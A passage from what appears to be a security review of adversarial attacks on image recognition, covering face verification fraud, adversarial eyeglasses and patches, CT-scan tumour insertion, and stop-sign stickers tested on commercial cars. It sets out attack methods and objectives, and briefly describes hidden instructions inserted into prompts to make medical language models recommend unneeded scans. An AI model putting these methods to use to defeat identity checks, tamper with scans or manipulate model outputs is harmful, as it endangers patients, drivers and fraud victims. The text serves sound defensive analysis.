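One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity with a single comparison, for example between a selfie and a passport photograph. One-to-many search starts without a claimed identity and compares a face with everyone in a gallery, such as a police watch list.

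The same error rate has very different consequences in the two cases. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A stranger who picks up someone's locked phone then has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it at each attempt. But if the system searches a gallery of a million people for someone who isn't in it, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

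With a gallery of 10,000 people, the chance is about 1% if the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent when the gallery contains relatives or twins.

None of these errors involves an attacker. The innocent person did not alter the picture and had no control over whom they resembled, so a wrongful match by a police system is not evidence that anyone attacked it.

In an impersonation attack, an impostor tries to raise their similarity score with one chosen person above the match threshold. Someone on a watch list would instead use a dodging attack, trying to push their similarity to their own stored picture below the threshold. Dodging does not help anyone get into another person's account, because someone who dodges a verification check only locks themselves out.

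### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Digital adversarial example | An image file with calculated changes to its pixels | A service that accepts uploaded pictures |
| Worn or printed pattern | Their own face, with a calculated pattern on or near it | In front of the camera |
| Presentation attack | A photo, mask or screen that imitates a face | In front of the camera |
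| Injection attack | A false picture or video in place of the camera's own | Behind the camera, inside the phone or computer |

The categories overlap. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack broadly enough to include a calculated pattern on a pair of glasses, because the wearer presents it to the camera to defeat the system. Presentation attacks such as masks and calculated patterns have separate rows here because they exploit different weaknesses. A mask works by looking like a face, while a calculated pattern causes the model to make an error even though a person still sees the wearer's own face. Digital adversarial examples also overlap with injection attacks, because they need one to reach any product that takes its own photograph.

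Products that verify people remotely usually add a liveness check, which looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. Presentation-attack detection is the technical name for the part that looks for photos, masks and screens. An injection attack avoids the physical camera altogether by replacing the live feed in software, as Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* explains. ("KYC" is short for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks must make.)

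### The eyeglass experiment of 2016

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues described the best-known worn attack in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). They first tried changing the whole face digitally, with full knowledge of the model, and succeeded every time. The changes averaged only 1.7 per pixel, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so printing would have destroyed the attack.

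They switched to eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of the picture and which people wear anyway. Because the frames can change colour as much as the attacker likes, the pattern can be strong enough to survive a printer and a camera. To impersonate a target t, they looked for the pattern r that minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} J(x + r,\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(r) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

Here J is the loss for the target's label, summed over a set X of photographs of the attacker so that one pattern works across small changes of pose. TV(r) is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and cameras capture such differences poorly. NPS(r) is large when the pattern contains colours that the printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

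Three of the researchers then wore printed frames, at a cost of about $0.22 a pair. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows. All three could dodge recognition, in 80% to 100% of their pictures. Impersonation was less consistent:

| Model | Target | Success, highest score wins | Success, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows 10 people | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
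| Knows 10 people | A fellow researcher | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Knows 10 people | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Knows 143 people | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Knows 143 people | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Knows 143 people | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The last column is closer to how a product would work, because an operator would normally reject a weak match. It also separates attacks from ordinary errors. At the chosen threshold, the smaller model accepted no ordinary impostors in the researchers' test, but it still accepted one wearer of the frames in three-quarters of her pictures.

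Sharif and colleagues trained these models themselves, and each model chose from a fixed list of people instead of comparing vectors computed from two face images. One man needed larger frames to fool the smaller model, which probably associated glasses with him because he was the only person who wore them in its training pictures.

They also attacked Face++, a commercial service on which they had trained a recogniser for ten people. They could see only its three most likely names and the confidence score for each. They attempted four impersonations, three times each, and every attempt succeeded. The average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, and the service allowed 50,000 free queries a month. Dodging was easier, since glasses in random colours worked immediately on several pictures. These attacks were all digital, and the 2016 results do not include any in which someone wore the frames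 in front of a camera connected to a commercial product. The group's follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), reported more robust and less conspicuous frames.

### Recent tests on commercial services

Attackers who can't see inside a product often have to build their attack on another model and hope it transfers, which can be unreliable. In *SAP-DIFF* (2025), researchers built adversarial patches on one public model, FaceNet, and tried them on three commercial services. The patches succeeded 3.5% of the time on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and never on Aliyun.

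The researchers did better with patches built against several models at once, especially on Face++. They suspect that Face++ has a similar design to one of those models. *FACESEC*, an earlier study of five face recognition systems, found that accurate knowledge of a network's architecture matters much more in black-box attacks than knowledge of its training data, which fits their explanation. A vendor that uses a well-known public architecture may therefore be easier to attack, even if it keeps its training pictures secret.

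*SAP-DIFF* also suggests that people could print such patches and wear them as masks to unlock phones or enter secure areas. Success against a service that accepts uploaded pictures would not show that this works. Some phones measure depth or use near-infrared light, which an upload service doesn't, and the patch would also have to remain effective after being printed and captured by a camera.

Some recent work deals with physical attacks, but these are meant for dodging, or avoiding recognition. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch built by adding soft-edged blobs one at a time and keeping those that most reduced the similarity between two pictures of the same person. The method requires no knowledge of the model, but it does require the model's exact similarity score after each query. A face-recognition door lock doesn't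 show that score, so an attacker would have to build the patch on another system and hope that it also works on the lock.

*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes a patch that the user displays on a smartphone screen. The researchers tested it on commercial services and a real camera without access to the models, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks at dodging, which means avoiding recognition. Holding a phone is more ordinary than wearing a printed patch on the face, so the attack is more plausible in a street or lobby. Dodging does not help someone impersonate another person to get into their bank account.

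The closest match to an impersonation attack on a product comes from MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, which reproduces an ATLAS record, MITRE's testers carried out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service to make it return a particular wrong identity. They combined adversarial machine learning with conventional hacking methods, such as using valid accounts. This shows that skilled testers can use the published techniques outside the laboratory, but a single exercise can't show how often they would succeed against other products.

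### Frauds that got past identity checks

The largest documented fraud began in Shanghai in 2018. Two people bought personal data and high-definition photographs on the black market and used an app to turn the photographs into videos of the faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A modified phone sent these videos to a government tax platform instead of footage from its camera, and the platform accepted them as live video of the person. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes the case, relying on prosecutors and a Chinese newspaper report.

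The group's shell company could then issue fake tax invoices, which prosecutors valued at 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, instead records that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The prosecutors' figure is the face value of the invoices, not the amount the group collected, and the tax that buyers evaded is presumably only part of that value. The actual loss remains unknown.

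A Dutch case has a firmer outcome because it ended in a conviction. In 2026 a court sentenced a 34-year-old Amsterdam man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for opening accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. Security.NL's report on the verdict, *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, gives the number of accounts as 47, while DutchNews' earlier report from the trial, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), gives 46. The man obtained some of the identity documents by advertising a flat and asking would-be tenants for copies.

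He used several kinds of false picture, including a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the identity document. Vector comparison explains why a blend can pass. If the vectors of two strangers are at right angles, their similarity is 0, but a vector exactly halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, so it would match both people at a threshold of 0.5. This is only a rough guide, because a network does not turn a blended picture into the exact halfway vector, but it shows that the selfie did not have to look just like the victim to score above the threshold.

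The court ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000. That excludes what people lost to fraudsters who posed as bank staff and used these accounts.

For at least one account, the system also accepted a passport that showed a woman and a selfie that showed a man, a mismatch that a clerk should have questioned. The bank found the account after an internal signal prompted it to investigate, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*.

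In the most recent case, Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia in August 2026 and accused him of changing his face live on video calls to a company that issues digital certificates. He allegedly made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people, holding forged identity cards that matched the false face. The company had already reported a series of suspicious requests when the face-changing software briefly failed and exposed his real face, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026). Police have not disclosed how many attempts succeeded, and the report mentions no financial loss.

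Vendors' figures suggest that attempts to defeat face recognition products in service are common. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports that Group-IB, a security company, recorded 8,065 attempts to inject deepfake images into one financial institution's liveness checks for loan applications between January and August 2025. This count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded, and Group-IB has an interest in the problem because it sells fraud protection.

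A later article, Biometric Update's *Global fraud escalation drives new wave of biometric and continuous verification*, links what appear to be the same 8,065 attempts to $347 million in verified losses. The earlier account does not include this figure, which would average about $43,000 per attempt, including those that failed. It is best left aside until someone explains how the institution calculated it.

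### Whether the fraudsters used adversarial examples

The accounts of the three criminal cases describe false pictures of real people and mention no pattern calculated from a model's gradient or scores. An adversarial example fools the model but not a person, who still recognises the eyeglass wearer, whereas a good deepfake of the victim would fool both. This difference matters for defence because the tax platform correctly matched an animated photograph of the victim with the victim's stored picture, and its fault was accepting the video as live.

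Adversarial training of the face matcher would therefore have done little against the Shanghai fraud. AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", but the steps in PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record, include animated photographs and a virtual camera, not the calculation of an adversarial example. Anyone who counts incidents by these labels will overestimate how often criminals use the research.

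The fraud is easier to classify as an evasion attack under a broad definition, because a liveness check is often a trained model and the false video gets past it. But the fraudsters needed only a convincing video, which they could make with ordinary face-animation software. They did not need any techniques from the research on small perturbations.

The Dutch blends are the closest of these cases to an adversarial example, because the matcher accepted them even though they weren't true pictures of the victim. But blending two faces is image editing and requires no calculation on the matcher's internals. Police also found that the man's phone contained a method for getting past Jumio, an identity-verification platform, and that he had asked ChatGPT how to bypass banks' checks.

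Evidence from criminal cases is much weaker for dodging than for impersonation. A bank eventually notices an account that its supposed owner never opened, but when someone walks past a watch-list camera unrecognised, nobody complains and there is probably no record. The absence of criminal cases involving printed patterns therefore does not mean that nobody has tried them.

The evidence on face recognition supports Adversa's conclusion about trust more than it supports the reasoning behind that conclusion. Outsiders defeated the main function of identity checks in service, in one case 47 times. But a buyer could not have predicted this from Adversa's count unless many of its face recognition cases involved false video or blended faces, and Adversa's table does not list those cases separately.

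### What tests of presentation-attack detection measure

Buyers often ask whether an independent laboratory has tested a product against ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the standard on testing and reporting. Such tests rest on two error rates:

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks the system accepts as genuine}}{\text{all attacks presented}}$$

$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine users the system rejects as attacks}}{\text{all genuine users presented}}$$

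APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that rejects everybody is useless but has an APCER of zero.

Operators do not always choose the strictest setting because it rejects more genuine users. Suppose 100,000 people apply for an account, 100 of them using a mask or a photograph, and the detector misses 5% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants. It stops 95 attackers and lets 5 through, but it also rejects 4,995 genuine applicants, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Staff who see so many false alarms will be tempted to relax the threshold or let rejected applicants try again, both of which help attackers.

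*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a large public comparison that NIST ran of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. Each algorithm had to distinguish genuine faces from attacks in ordinary still pictures or video. According to NIST's announcement, the comparison was partly meant to check developers' claims about what their software can detect.

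Ngan and colleagues report results separately for each type of attack, which matters because an average would hide a type that nearly always works. Several developers' algorithms reliably detected printed photos, replays on a screen, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Some other types produced high error rates in every algorithm tested. An attacker can choose the type, so the worst result is a better guide to risk than the typical one.

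Trade coverage was more optimistic. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* concludes that the best software should give businesses confidence that they are catching most spoofs, and adds that combining several algorithms improves the results. But few algorithms may belong in that top group. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*, which reports one vendor's interpretation of its own results, says that only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the test with realistic silicone masks. The article does not give the detection rate at which this comparison applies.

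Several features of NIST's test limit what it can tell a buyer:

- Descriptions of all the attack types were already public, so developers could prepare for them. A new kind of mask may do better.
- NIST used archived images, so no attacker could adjust a mask after a failed attempt.
- It tested software on ordinary pictures. It left out depth cameras, near-infrared light and systems that ask the user to respond to instructions, so its error rates may be too pessimistic for phones with such hardware.
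- The error rates describe the detector alone. An impostor also has to get past the face matcher. If the detector misses 5% of masks and the matcher accepts 60% of those it misses, 3% of attempts succeed.

The most serious gap for remote identity checks is that APCER covers only presentation attacks, which a person shows to the camera, and an injected video bypasses the camera. The Shanghai platform could have had a very low APCER for photos and masks and still have accepted the fraudsters' video. A detector may detect flaws in an injected deepfake, but its APCER does not measure how often.

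Biometric Update quotes figures from Liminal and Unico, two companies in the identity industry, in which physical presentation attacks make up 30.9% of fraud cases, simple injection attacks 45.8%, and advanced deepfakes or manipulated monitors 23.3%. The last group may include some screens held up to a camera, which are also presentation attacks. Even if the whole group were counted that way, a test limited to presentation attacks would cover at most about 54% of the cases. The figures may not represent other companies' customers, but they are reason to doubt that a presentation-attack test is enough for a bank that enrols customers remotely.

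### Protection against false video

Testers at iProov, which sells face verification, have repeated the basic Shanghai method with newer tools. They injected face-swapped video into a mobile identity check, passed its liveness check and completed verification under a false identity, according to Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. ATLAS accepted the result as a case study. This was a demonstration in a test environment, not a fraud, and iProov benefits commercially from the finding.

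The obvious remedy is to check where the video comes from as well as what it shows. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* argues that companies need injection-attack detection and cryptographic protection in addition to liveness checks, and that injection-attack detection could have stopped the man in Murcia. This is plausible but untested in his case. Checking the video's source is difficult because the attacker owns the phone or computer and may be able to alter the software that reports on the camera.

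Returning to human checkers would solve only part of the problem. A clerk would probably have stopped the Dutch application that paired a woman's passport with a man's selfie, but might have approved a smooth live deepfake shown beside a forged card with the same face. In both European cases, the organisation acted on other grounds for suspicion, an internal signal at ABN AMRO and a series of unusual requests at the Spanish company. Such controls can limit the damage, but in the Dutch case the man had already opened dozens of accounts.

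## Medical imaging and road-sign recognition: image attacks where errors injure

Someone may be injured when a model misreads a medical scan or a road sign, whereas victims mostly lose money or data when criminals get past a malware detector or an identity check. Medical imaging and road-sign recognition both rely on image recognition, so the many papers on attacking image classifiers should apply better to them than to malware detection. The main results for medical imaging come from research models and one hospital's network, while road-sign researchers have also tested cars that anyone can buy.

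### Attacks on three diagnostic models

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) made an early case that medicine is unusually exposed to adversarial examples. A version of the argument appeared in *Science* in 2019. The team trained three classifiers on public data, each modelled on a well-known published system. The first looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the second for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The retina task was the closest to a product, because in April 2018 the FDA had announced its first approval of image-reading software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician, and that software also looked for diabetic eye disease.

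The researchers attacked each classifier in two ways. One was projected gradient descent, with changes too small for a person to see. The other was a patch, a visible pattern that they calculated once and could then place anywhere on any picture. As a control, they made patches from real pictures that the classifier had labelled with the most confidence. The table gives each classifier's accuracy:

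| Pictures | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real picture | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy near zero means the attacker could reverse nearly every diagnosis. Under the invisible white-box attack, the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught almost none of these errors.

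Accuracy can also hide a failure. With a patch from a real picture, the X-ray classifier was still right 92.1% of the time, but its AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Most of the X-rays presumably showed healthy lungs, so a classifier that called nearly every patient healthy would usually be right. Even an ordinary patch made this classifier almost useless for finding disease.

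The black-box attacker in these tests knew the target's architecture, because Finlayson and colleagues built the attack on a second model with the same architecture. They consider this realistic because nearly all successful medical classifiers of the time used one of a few standard architectures, and because makers will probably have to publish their designs to win doctors' trust. But they did not attack any product in service.

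### The fraud motive

Finlayson and colleagues expected the attacker to be someone inside the health system who wants money. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required an AI model to confirm from a photograph that each operation was necessary, a dishonest dermatologist could add invisible noise to the photographs and get every operation approved.

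A drug company could also alter scans so that tumours appear to shrink during a trial, and an insurer could make mild eye disease look healthy to avoid paying for surgery. An eye clinic could cover its camera lens with a patch calculated to fool the software, which would alter every picture as it was taken. The researchers tested their patches only digitally, so they have not shown that the lens attack works.

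Clinics can commit fraud more easily without adversarial attacks. Many already upcode, billing for a more expensive diagnosis or procedure than the correct one. A clinic could also submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues respond that an insurer could detect a borrowed picture because retinas, X-rays and skin are nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, whereas adversarial noise leaves the patient's identity intact.

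This answer holds only if the insurer lets a model decide from the picture and also checks whose picture it is. A fraudster could simply upcode if no model decides, or submit someone else's picture if nobody checks. Finlayson and colleagues present both practices as things insurers might do in future, and they label their fraud scenarios hypothetical. Fraudsters do have a motive, but in 2018 they had little reason to calculate adversarial noise.

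### Scans that deceive radiologists

A radiologist can still see a patient's true condition in an image with invisible noise, but the attack in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) changes what the scan shows. It adds lung tumours to CT scans, which are three-dimensional X-ray images, or removes tumours from them. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

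The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and uses one of two networks to fill the gap so that it matches the surrounding tissue. The network trained on large tumours inserts a tumour, and the one trained on tiny harmless nodules inserts healthy-looking tissue. The software then adds noise to hide the blur and pastes the cube back. Mirsky and colleagues trained both networks on 888 free scans, taking 26 hours for each on a single graphics card.

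Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 scans without being told that 60 had been altered. The software had added tumours to 30 scans and removed every tumour from another 30. By the counts in the results table, the radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings with added tumours and missed it in 81 of the 90 with tumours removed. The paper's text gives higher rates for removal, 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, perhaps because these count tumours instead of patients. The radiologists thought that all the added tumours needed follow-up and that a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

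Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. They report in their introduction that the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, but they give 70% and 90% in their results section. Three radiologists read five scans of each kind, so 60% and 87% would be 9 and 13 of 15 readings, and none of these rates is precise. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes and had little confidence in their judgements.

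An AI model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer did no better. Mirsky and colleagues write that it misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, although their table shows it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours had been removed from the scans.

Making the model robust would not have solved this problem. An altered scan does show a tumour, so a perfect model would report one, just as the Shanghai tax platform correctly matched a false video to the victim's face. A human reader protects patients against invisible noise but does little against this kind of tampering. The hospital has to make sure the scan it reads is the one the scanner took.

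### Where someone could alter a scan

In a typical hospital, a workstation beside the scanner sends each scan over the internal network to a central archive, where radiologists open it. Mirsky and colleagues tested one hospital's network with the hospital's permission. They waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, between the CT scanner and the network. Connecting the device took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from the waiting room about 20 metres away.

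Researchers scanned a medical dummy to test the attack and found that the hospital's system sent the scan unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations worldwide, told them that hospitals do not usually encrypt this traffic and that some archives could not.

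Taken together, the two studies suggest several places where someone could alter a picture:

| Place | Who could alter the picture there | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | The clinic that takes the picture | A person who checks for a visible patch |
| Scanner's workstation | A technician, a false service engineer or malware | Software updates and access controls |
| Cable to the archive | Anyone who can attach a small device | Encryption |
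| Central archive | An insider or an intruder with a stolen password | A digital signature added by the scanner |
| Radiologist's computer | Malware, including in the viewing program | Updated antivirus software |
| File sent to an insurer | The clinic that sends the bill | A code calculated from the original file and stored elsewhere |

A digital signature lets the radiologist's software detect any change made to a file after the scanner signed it. The standard format for medical scans already has a place for a signature, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital use one.

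An intruder who can reach the archive could instead edit the patient's record, which Raff and colleagues describe as simpler, or lock the files for ransom. Altering the scan makes more sense when the deception has to fool a specialist who examines it. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a person who fakes an accident, adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan and claims on their disability insurance. They expect such a fraudster to choose a small clinic over a hospital. Neither group reports a real case of someone altering a scan for money or to hurt a patient.

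### Recent work on medical models

Later researchers have extended these attacks to more kinds of medical image. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports that changing a single pixel could produce adversarial images from nearly every type of medical dataset tested. However, *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies and found that they covered too few kinds of dataset, relied too much on toy benchmarks and used inconsistent measures of success.

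They also note that a single pixel matters more in a low-resolution image. It is one of 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, but one of six million in a 2,000-by-3,000-pixel X-ray. If the software shrinks the X-ray before the model reads it, one altered pixel will mostly blend into its neighbours. An attacker who can edit only the original X-ray therefore has a much harder task than one who can edit the shrunken version.

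A clinic that earns money from scans could also profit by manipulating a language model, without altering any images. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) used 1,200 patient notes to test attacks on 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. One aim was to make the models recommend long lists of unneeded X-rays, CT scans and MRIs. In one method, whoever runs the medical assistant adds hidden instructions to the user's question before the model receives it.

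These models received only text. None of the three works measures attacks on a current product that reads scans or on a current vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The near-zero accuracies from 2018 show that medical images have no special protection against gradient attacks, but they do not estimate how accurate 2026 products would be under attack.

### What the FDA asks of makers

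The FDA's current guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), was issued on 3 February. It recommends how makers should design and label a device to keep it secure, and what evidence they should submit before selling it. The recommendations are not binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), but makers also have legal duties under Section 524B of the main US law on drugs and devices. According to Med Device Guide (2026), an industry website, they must maintain procedures that give reasonable assurance of security, and they must list the software components in each device.

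Open Security Architecture's *FDA Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* summarises the guidance under its previous title and lists threat modelling, authentication, cryptography, security testing, software updates and monitoring after sale. According to Med Device Guide, the 2026 revision mainly updated references to another regulation, so the list should still apply.

Authentication and cryptography are the right tools against tampering on a hospital network. However, the duties apply to makers, and a hospital can leave its equipment's encryption switched off. The summary does not list adversarial examples separately, although a maker could cover them under threat modelling and security testing.

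Separate FDA guidance on AI devices is less advanced. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still a draft in July 2026, marked "Not for implementation". It recommends what makers should include in their applications to sell AI devices and how they should manage the software over its lifetime. The FDA has put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. The agency had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, so most AI devices that hospitals can buy reached the market before any final version.

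### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs have a more obvious attacker, because anyone can walk up to one. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed limit. They designed the stickers to look like ordinary graffiti, which drivers ignore. To find the pattern δ, they minimised

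$$\lambda \,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; NPS \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

The mask M confines the pattern to the areas the stickers will cover, and the first term keeps the pattern weak. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, as in the eyeglass experiment. The last term averages the loss for the attacker's chosen label y* over many pictures of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, so one set of stickers has to work throughout a vehicle's approach. T_i turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in each picture.

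The researchers attacked two classifiers that they had built and had full knowledge of. They photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier classified it as a 45 mph limit from all 15 positions, and the second as a limit of 80 from 12 of them. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera on the car. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the second.

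The researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, so these classifiers did not have to find it. When software chose the crop partly at random, the attack success rates fell to 70% and 60%. A car needs an object detector, which has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the attack failed against such detectors. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector, and other researchers soon published more attacks on detectors.

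*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car's commercial recognition system in real driving conditions. The researchers had no access to the model and believed this was the first such success. The paper did not establish how many other cars would make the same mistake.

### Tests on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested 2023 and 2024 model-year cars from four of the best-selling brands in the United States. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between research models in physical tests. One was a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, adapted for detectors. None of the code was public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice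 from the original researchers.

The researchers built each attack on two public detectors and printed the results for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

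In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. The other two, where it succeeded every time, both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The attack that had transferred best in its original paper, at 89.8%, did not work on any of the four cars.

| Test | Target | Attacker's knowledge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, drive-by | Two research classifiers | Full | 84.8% and 87.5% of frames |
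| Three hiding attacks, original papers | Research detectors | Transfer only | 51.6% on average |
| The same attacks, rebuilt | Four commercial cars | Transfer only | 6.67% (6 of 90 drives) |

None of the four cars matched the 6.67% average. Three resisted every attack, while the fourth missed the stop sign in two of the six stop-sign attacks. A saboteur does not need to know which car is coming, because an altered sign stays in place until a vulnerable car passes.

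Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is too high because it counts all sales by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also ran only three drives per combination, and an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three in about 30% of such tests.

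### Why the attacks worked less well on cars

Part of the gap comes from how much the attackers knew about the model, since Eykholt and colleagues made white-box attacks, while Wang and colleagues had to rely on transfer.

The cars' memory also makes signs harder to hide. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for up to a minute and then drove past. Three of the four cars still remembered it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others, the chances of hiding a real sign and of making the car see a false one are

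$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign at all five but a 97% chance of making a false one appear in at least one. Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over all frames, which would give 50% in both cases. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to recalculate the results of the three hiding attacks on six research detectors. The average transfer rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result on the cars.

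Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed had memory. Poor transfer between models probably accounts for much of the difference.

The test conditions may also have made the attack harder. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gives a car about 22 seconds to notice the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If the car checks for the sign once per second and the attack hides it with probability 0.8 each time, the formula gives the attacker a 0.7% chance of hiding it every time at 5 mph and a 41% chance at 30 mph. The checks are not really independent, since the sign and the model stay the same, so the true difference is probably smaller.

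Another reason to be cautious about the failed attacks is that Wang and colleagues counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. At 30 mph, a car that first detects the sign from seven metres away has about half a second before reaching it, far too little time to stop.

However, the researchers measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. An attentive driver can still read a stop sign with stickers on it. In Rushby's terms, the car's failure to recognise the sign is a hazard, which leads to an accident only if the driver misses the sign too. A saboteur could also endanger everyone by removing or covering the sign. But people would soon report a missing sign, whereas one that looks vandalised may stay up for months.

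### Few papers and many papers

The low number of papers on medical imaging is not evidence of low risk. Standard attack methods from image classification worked on all three diagnostic models that Finlayson and colleagues built, and Mirsky and colleagues needed only free data and one graphics card to deceive radiologists. Patients have been protected mainly because attackers need access and have easier ways to make money from fraud. Both can change, for example if insurers begin to pay claims based on a model's output.

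These results also do not support Adversa's suggestion that neglected applications are at greater risk than popular ones. The diagnostic models used the same architecture as many ordinary image classifiers and had no special defences, so they failed as one would expect any undefended classifier to fail. A fair comparison would need to test products of both kinds against the same attack.

Research on road signs shows that a large number of papers can prove little about products. Several years of published attacks had suggested success rates of 50% or more, but in the first test on several cars, only two of 30 combinations worked. Those two demonstrated a fault in one car, which Wang and colleagues reported to its maker. They did not test false signs on the cars, although their formula suggests that these are the more promising attack. A car that brakes for a stop sign that isn't there could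 cause a collision even if its driver is attentive.

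## Whether real attackers use published methods, and how to judge a critical product

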